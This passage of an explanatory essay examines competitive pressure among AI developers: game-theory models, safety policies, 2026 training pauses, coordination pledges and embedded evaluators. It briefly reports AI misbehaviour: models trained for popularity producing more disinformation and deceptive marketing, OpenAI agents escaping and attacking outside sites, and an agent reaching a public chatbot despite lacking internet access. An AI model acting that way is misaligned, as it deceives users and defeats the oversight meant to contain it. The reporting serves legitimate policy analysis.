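| Populist election language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False social media claims | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is the rise in Qwen's rate from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%. The summary also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. With a second simulated audience, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased on average, false election claims didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour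 fell slightly.

The experiment supports a modest version of Alexander's idea. Selection for popularity can erode honesty even when nobody asks for lies, much as selection removes art from his island of rats. But a company with no competitors could get the same result by training a model to please customers. El and Zou didn't vary the number of competitors or let rival models adapt to one another, so they tested the effect of rewarding persuasion rather than the effect of competition.

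### From players to companies

Unlike the two-button race, role-playing games let people negotiate, keep secrets and react to crises. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) draws on dozens of sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. The evidence is facilitators' observations without a comparison group, and the rules of any such game reflect its designers' assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how fast it improves.

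Games of this kind cannot be used to estimate how likely OpenAI or Google is to skip a safety test. A volunteer who risks a bonus of a few pounds in a 20-minute session has no board, investors or regulator to answer to, and never meets the same rival again. A company's decision also involves many people, some of whom may warn the public or refuse to carry it out.

Games are more useful for comparing rules, because researchers can randomly assign players to different rules, which they can't do with frontier developers. Researchers could let only some pairs see each other's moves, or let only some pairs sign an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. If an agreement collapsed even among volunteers who understood it and could see every move, that would be a reason to doubt it would hold between companies. Success among volunteers would be weaker evidence, because companies have far more to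 gain by cheating and many more ways to hide it.

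## What AI companies have done under competition

Since 2023, competing frontier developers have made safety promises, weakened some of them, hurried some tests and paused some training. Anthropic once promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. It later withdrew the promise, and the main reason it gave was that its competitors might not stop too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it trained or released more powerful models, and it would pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

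Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy in what it called a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards it had planned for models that might help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable.

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit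 to following the second list if other developers don't.

This is close to Alexander's account of the garment maker who can't raise wages by himself. But Anthropic added that the situation it feared, in which a reckless rival would force it to choose, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face the trap later.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for changing its promise to pause. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some of the highest safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve alone. Anthropic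 cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Even without competitors, a company that promised to pause until it met that standard would have to pause indefinitely or rewrite the promise.

The old promise was also less absolute than Anthropic's 2026 account suggests. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

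### What Anthropic promises now

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains Anthropic's commitments about competitors. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
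| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first row, Anthropic commits to slow down when it has a comfortable lead, as a developer in a multipolar trap should, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead. The second row is a conditional commitment of the kind a player in a stag hunt would make.

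Neither row covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Most of the race models predict that developers are most tempted to cut corners in this situation. The second row also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining that evidence for each of four competitors, it would have only a 41% chance of obtaining it for all four. Without much better verification, this commitment may never take effect, even if every company is being careful.

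Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 leaves the three situations and the commitments attached to them unchanged. The April revision, which Anthropic described as mostly clarifications, added that the company might also pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This addition allows a pause but doesn't require one.

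Version 3.0 also made it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competition as a justification. If the company cites competition as a reason to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These requirements may embarrass Anthropic but don't slow its competitors.

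### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

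These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they let the least careful company determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. The test of overall risk is also weak because each company would apply it separately. If five companies had similar clauses, and each decided that adding two percentage points to the chance of a disaster wasn't meaningful, together they would add about ten, much as Hardin's herdsmen together ruin their pasture.

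OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reached similar positions, OpenAI ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Each will do less than it thinks ideal if a competitor does much less. A company in a multipolar trap would be expected to write such a clause, but so would a company that simply wanted more freedom.

### Less time for testing

One of the best-documented cases of hurried safety testing concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of the model for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

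In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas earlier testers had months. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities appeared only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

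Faster testing isn't always worse, and both reports rely largely on unnamed insiders. But a one-week test will miss a danger that takes two months to find, and a fixed launch date is the kind of pressure described in the race models.

### The summer of 2026

The July statement by AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories on its website, slightly fewer than Fortune counted. It asks for government help in building tools to slow AI development, but doesn't ask any company to slow down yet.

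In their personal comments, the signatories disagreed somewhat about what companies can do in the meantime. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

At about the same time, his own employer, OpenAI, paused part of its training. The pause came in late July, after its agents escaped, and lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the pause applied to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. At the time of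 publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for better security.

OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The figure covers only the monitored work, so it isn't directly comparable with Alexander's estimate that proposed safety rules would cost 1–2% of a training budget. But it supports the premise that serious precautions slow companies down. If the supply of chips is fixed, adding a fifth more work for monitoring leaves about a sixth less capacity for everything else.

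OpenAI also slowed development of a model called Astra. On August 7 it told Axios that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "critical" ability in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the adjustment clause, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

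OpenAI's restraint was brief. *Path to Astra* confirms that the model was critical and that the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had begun rolling the model out to customers by early September, about a month after it first warned about the model.

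### September 12

On September 12, the heads of four rival companies agreed in public within nine hours. Amodei (2026) came first, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer, and the attack by OpenAI's agents showed what a more capable group of them might do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

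*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier", and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed "working through".

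None of the replies contained a speed limit, a date or a penalty. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to take regardless of what the others did was to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Amodei left limits on speed to coordination between companies, and he thought some of that coordination would need government help to be legal. He also thought that democratic countries could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

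David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI stopped again eight days later, though not because of the dare. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and all internal use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix, according to Kahn. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, and that OpenAI didn't rule out more pauses. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

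Anthropic found security failures of its own when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Qianlong, the only source for the company's response, reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training that wasn't essential. On November 30 Amodei announced a clearer delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

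| When | Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

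Each company made these decisions alone. OpenAI was fixing problems after its own systems had failed or a model had alarmed it. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of pacing, because Anthropic acted before any failure forced it to.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, when the new model is much stronger. As one would expect of a company that fears being overtaken, Anthropic will accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if its competitors must wait too.

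### Whether progress slowed

The best evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Using internal company data, METR estimated that in October, the month after the chief executives' exchange, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research.

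A second METR report, published on November 20, found that the length of the longest tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate, a six-week delay postpones about 30% growth in task length, and a 14-day wait about 9%. These figures assume that all progress stops during the delay, but none of the pauses stopped everything. OpenAI kept its smaller experiments going in August, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to pretrain the next one.

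Progress hadn't slowed noticeably by November. This doesn't prove that the promises were empty. October's model improvements depended on research and computing power from months before, and Anthropic's longest delay had barely begun. Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved without its pauses. Amodei had also warned in September that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. But if he meant a real slowdown, there should be longer gaps between model generations in 2027, or smaller improvements from one to the next.

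METR's work also shows how hard it is to check a competitor's speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Competitors who trusted that report would have underestimated Anthropic's speed, and the details that would have corrected them could also have helped them catch up.

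On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That threshold is also its test for a highly capable model, so the commitments in Appendix A are now relevant. Neither commitment to delay clearly applies. The first applies only if Anthropic has no close competitors, and it has some. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk, which Anthropic could hardly have after OpenAI's repeated escapes. Anthropic postponed its pretraining anyway, going further than Appendix A required.

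### A common measure and a trigger

To slow down together, AI companies have to agree on what to measure and at what level to stop, and by early December 2026 they had not agreed on either.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, calls for shared measurements and incident reports to make collective action easier. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still promised that concrete proposals for pacing would come "soon".

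OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* came out on November 30, a few hours after Amodei announced his delay. It argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI proposed measuring progress with perplexity and other tests.

Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

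(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks, which he considers open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

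Comparing companies' models would still take some care, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If a second model splits the same text into twice as many tokens and gives each a probability of one half, it gives the whole text the same probability as the first model does, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Developers would have to use the same text and correct for how each model splits it. They would also have to keep that text out of training, since a model can score well on a passage it has memorised.

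Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious objection. He doubts that perplexity tracks the full range of a model's abilities, and expects that limiting it would push developers to work harder on post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining. The year's pauses illustrate his point. OpenAI's first pause was in reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity might have constrained the run that Anthropic postponed but not the one that worried OpenAI.

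Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once, which is harder to game but gives the companies more to argue about when the measures disagree. Anthropic later shared information about its own perplexity scores, so the two companies have at least begun to exchange the same kind of number.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh a judgement of movable limits in general. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves along a rising threshold, and they all know where it is. But a limit won't restrain a developer in a hurry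 if each developer decides for itself when the limit may rise.

### Could they simply slow down?

Sacks was right that nothing physically prevents the companies from slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) makes the same observation, and quotes Altman's view that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But Sacks's dare to slow down is a poor test of sincerity, because a developer that truly wants everyone to slow down may still race if it has to choose alone, and Sacks would wrongly judge it insincere. He also spent that day promoting the argument that slowing down would let China catch up, which, if true, is an honest reason to decline his dare.

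In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in about ten weeks, though no one else had promised to do the same. This disproves the claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI described the pauses as a competitive disadvantage, but it launched Astra between them and kept selling its products throughout.

It remains plausible that no company can stop alone for long. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and its agents had attacked other companies and some government websites, so pausing protected it from lawsuits and regulators as well as protecting the public. Slowing down for a year because of a danger that every developer shares would cost a company far more and benefit it less. No frontier developer has tried this, so the claim that it would be ruinous is also untested.

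That leaves room for excuses. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if somebody else were in charge of it. Pachocki argues that a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't. Any developer can use this argument, including the fastest, and it becomes more useful as the technology gets more dangerous, because there is more reason to keep it out of worse hands. The argument also presents a decision by a few executives as something nobody controls. Still, the pressure on a company may be real even if the company welcomes it.

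One way to judge whether a trap explains a company's failure to take precautions is to look at precautions that competitors can't easily exploit, such as letting in outside evaluators, publishing incidents or leaving enough time for inexpensive tests. A trap explains very little of any failure to take these. Another way is to look at what the company has offered its rivals. If every company would slow down provided the others did, any of them could publish a conditional commitment that named the companies, the limit and the inspector, and wait for the others to sign. Anthropic's Appendix A states a condition but doesn't name the companies or an inspector. OpenAI's November proposal invites everyone but sets no limit.

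Anthropic itself waits 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. This gap is weak evidence that competition keeps Anthropic from waiting longer, because a company can safely ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass. An offer from Anthropic to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google did would be much stronger evidence.

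## Agreements companies can make among themselves

A company can make a conditional commitment by offering to wait if named rivals also wait. This is fairly safe, because the company can carry on as before if its rivals refuse. How much the offer achieves depends on which game, in the game theory sense, the companies are playing.

### Pledges that bind only if everyone signs

Suppose five developers each choose whether to race or pace. In a stag hunt, one developer's payoffs might look like this:

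| | The other four all pace | At least one of them races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 50 | 10 |
| **Race** | 40 | 30 |

Pacing is the better choice for a developer only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all four others will pace. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must consider each of them about 90% likely to pace, because 0.9⁴ is roughly two thirds. Five developers who would all like to pace could easily trust each other less than that.

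Suppose the five developers draft a pledge to pace that takes effect only if all of them sign, like the contract Kel proposed for the fish farms. A developer that signs gets 50 if the others also sign. If any of them refuses, it is free to race and gets 30, the same as if it had never signed. Signing can't leave it worse off, so it doesn't have to trust the others to sign. Once the pledge is in force, a developer that expects the others to keep it gets 50 by keeping it and only 40 by breaking it.

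If racing while the others pace is worth 70 instead of 40, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. All five companies still have a reason to sign a pledge they expect to hold, since each gets 50 if all pace and 30 if all race. But each would gain 20 by breaking it, so this pledge also needs inspectors and a way to penalize violators. The penalty would have to exceed 20 if inspectors caught every violation, and 40 if they caught half.

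An all-or-nothing pledge gives every developer a veto. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, all five will sign only 59% of the time. A pledge that needed four signatures would take effect 92% of the time, but the fifth developer could then race. With the payoffs above, that would leave the other four with 10 each. A lower threshold makes sense only if the missing developer is too far behind to matter.

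Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and tells the others, who pause similar work until adequate precautions are in place. Under such a scheme, OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra's hacking ability could have stopped similar work at Anthropic and Google. One weakness is that developers have a reason to test carelessly, because they have to stop if they find a dangerous ability.

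### Paying people to sign

A developer risks little by signing a pledge that takes effect only if every developer signs. But if it expects another developer to refuse, it has no reason to sign, and even a small drawback, such as annoying its investors, is enough to deter it.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike before a flood. If everyone helps, each person gains 900. Someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950, and someone who builds while the others stay at home loses 100. People may stay at home because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope for a free ride. Even townspeople who would never knowingly take a free ride will stay at home if they expect everyone else to.

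The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by starting work only if enough volunteers turn up. If he starts only when everyone turns up, no one can benefit without helping either. But if walking to the town hall takes any effort, people who expect the plan to fail will stay at home and cause it to fail.

Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if the plan fails. In a later example, from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a project is worth $100 to each person and a sponsor asks each for $80. If too few people agree, the sponsor returns the money and adds a bonus. With ten people, a rule that all must sign and a $5 bonus, one person's gains are:

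| | The other nine all sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | $20 | $5 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so everyone signs and the sponsor never pays the bonus. If the project costs $800, a sponsor could charge each signer almost $100 and keep nearly $200, although Tabarrok expects competition between sponsors to push the price down towards $80. He reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses have also worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

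A foundation could make the same offer to the five developers. A bonus worth 5 would give a developer 35 instead of 30 if it signed and another developer refused. The bonus could be small by the industry's standards, because it only has to exceed the cost of signing.

The contract works less well when the sponsor doesn't know how much each party values the result. Tabarrok works out a case in which the project costs nothing and people's private values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a large group, a sponsor seeking the highest profit sets terms under which the project goes ahead only half the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this uncertainty stops such contracts from raising much money in most realistic conditions. AI developers disagree widely about the danger, and a developer that preferred a general race would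 refuse to sign while the others collected their bonuses.

Pacing also has to continue for years, unlike a donation, which is made once. The bonus doesn't stop a developer from cheating later. To deter cheating, developers could each leave a deposit with a neutral party and lose it if inspectors caught them racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a deposit worth more than 20 would be enough if inspectors caught every cheat.

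### How pledges helped to end footbinding

For centuries, many Chinese parents bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the girls were crippled. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains the custom as a self-enforcing convention. Families wanted brides with bound feet for their sons, so parents who stopped on their own risked leaving their daughters unmarried. An imperial edict against the practice failed in 1847.

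Reformers succeeded in ending footbinding around the turn of the twentieth century. According to The Communication Initiative, they told people that the rest of the world didn't bind women's feet, explained the advantages of natural feet, and formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered because it gave members' daughters men to marry. One society, founded in 1897, grew to 300,000 members. Big Think's *How to Change Society* cites Mackie's example of a rural area south of Beijing, where 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did.

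Mackie suggested in 1996 that the same method could end female genital cutting in Africa. Two years later, he learned that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his theory had invented a similar pledge, which succeeded in the village of Malicounda and spread to others nearby. This supports his account better than the Chinese history does, because he made the suggestion before he knew the result. The Chinese history is also open to other explanations. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that footbinding kept girls sitting at home to spin and weave, and that it declined when factory cloth made their work less valuable.

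The families Mackie described were in a stag hunt. Once enough others had joined the promise to stop footbinding, a family had no reason to bind its daughter's feet in secret. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma, however, would gain by racing in secret. Families could also see whether their neighbours kept the promise, at least by the time of a wedding.

The pledge against foot-binding could also start small. A few hundred families who married among themselves were better off at once, even if the rest of China carried on as before. But if only two of the five AI developers pace themselves, they lose ground to the other three and the danger remains. A pacing pledge therefore has to include nearly every serious competitor from the beginning, which is much harder than recruiting one family at a time.

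### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies more willing to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a developer gets *a* if both sides cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other side will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

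*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

High trust, one of the factors, means a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs, and therefore how much trust a developer needs. In the stag hunt above, if the four other developers count as one side, *a* is 50, *b* is 10, *c* is 40 and *d* is 30. The developer then needs *p* to be above 67%. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time by 10.

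| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust needed | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared upside** | *a* rises to 60 | 50% | Customers pay more for carefully built AI |
| **Low exposure** | *b* rises to 20 | 50% | The winner shares its profits with the others |
| **Low advantage** | *c* falls to 30 | 50% | A careless developer has to pay for the harm it causes |
| **Shared downside** | *d* falls to 20 | 50% | Developers learn that a careless race is worse for them than they had thought |

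In the prisoner's dilemma, where *c* is 70, no amount of trust would make cooperation worthwhile, and neither would any of these four changes. Developers would need a change of more than 20 in *a* or *c*. Askell and colleagues conclude that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' intentions, doing safety research together, letting outsiders see more of the development process, and rewarding careful companies. Companies can open up gradually, so that nobody risks much at each step. Askell and colleagues also mention OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This was an early conditional commitment,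 but it relied on OpenAI to recognise such a project, and a company that considers itself the most careful may never decide that a rival qualifies.

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects their plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the institute's work and impose serious penalties, whereas Responsible Care has no such oversight.

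### Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied commons governed by their own users, including Swiss pastures and Spanish irrigation canals that villagers and farmers had shared for generations. She identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet, but frontier AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Clear limits on who may use the resource** | Partly met. There are few frontier developers, but new ones can appear |
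| **Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly** | Not met. The developers have no common limit on speed |
| **Users can help to change the rules** | Partly met. Developers can negotiate, but the public has no seat |
| **Monitors who are users or answer to them** | Partly met. Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but don't answer to their rivals |
| **Penalties that start small and grow** | Not met |
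| **Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes** | Not met between rival companies |
| **Authorities accept the users' right to organise** | Doubtful, because of competition law |
| **Larger systems are built up from smaller groups** | Not met between American and Chinese developers |

Monitoring often took little effort in Ostrom's cases. Where farmers took turns drawing water, the next farmer in line stood by the canal and could see if his neighbour took too long. A developer can't watch a rival's training run this way.

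Farmers could also adjust their rules after a bad year, but developers might not get a second chance after a catastrophe. Ostrom's conditions describe what lasting arrangements had in common, so an agreement between developers that lacks several of them might still work. Some gaps would be easy to fill. For example, developers could agree in advance on a panel to settle disputes and a small first penalty, such as making the breach public.

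### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped its safety policy would start a race to the top, which is an alternative to a formal agreement. As Amodei describes it, a company shows that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and its rivals then have to compete on safety too.

Amodei has offered some evidence that this happens. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that Anthropic worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, early on, when it had no commercial use, and that other companies then followed. Anthropic also points to the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after its own. A newer example is the promise to admit embedded evaluators, which OpenAI matched within a day, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

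These examples show that rivals sometimes copy each other's safety measures, though some companies might have done the same work anyway. The measures were also fairly cheap and easy to see, and they could help a company attract staff or customers. Slowing down for a year would be expensive, and customers might never notice the benefit. Anthropic's promise to pause didn't last. A good example can be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. A company can also copy a rival's promise in name but deliver less.

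### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. In Amodei's plan, they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its finished models and how it trains them. He calls this the key step in making any promise to pace development verifiable, and compares it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

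Outside testers used to see mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The problem behind the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents arose earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. They also reveal little about a company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

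Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower.

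| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

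Altman had promised to match Anthropic on employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

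The visits are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. A company that meant to cheat on a pacing agreement could wait until the evaluators had left.

Both companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish claims based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how redactions limit its conclusions, so readers can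 at least see where OpenAI has withheld something.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. METR and Apollo are at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Bank supervisors have an advantage here because they work for the government and a bank can't send them away.

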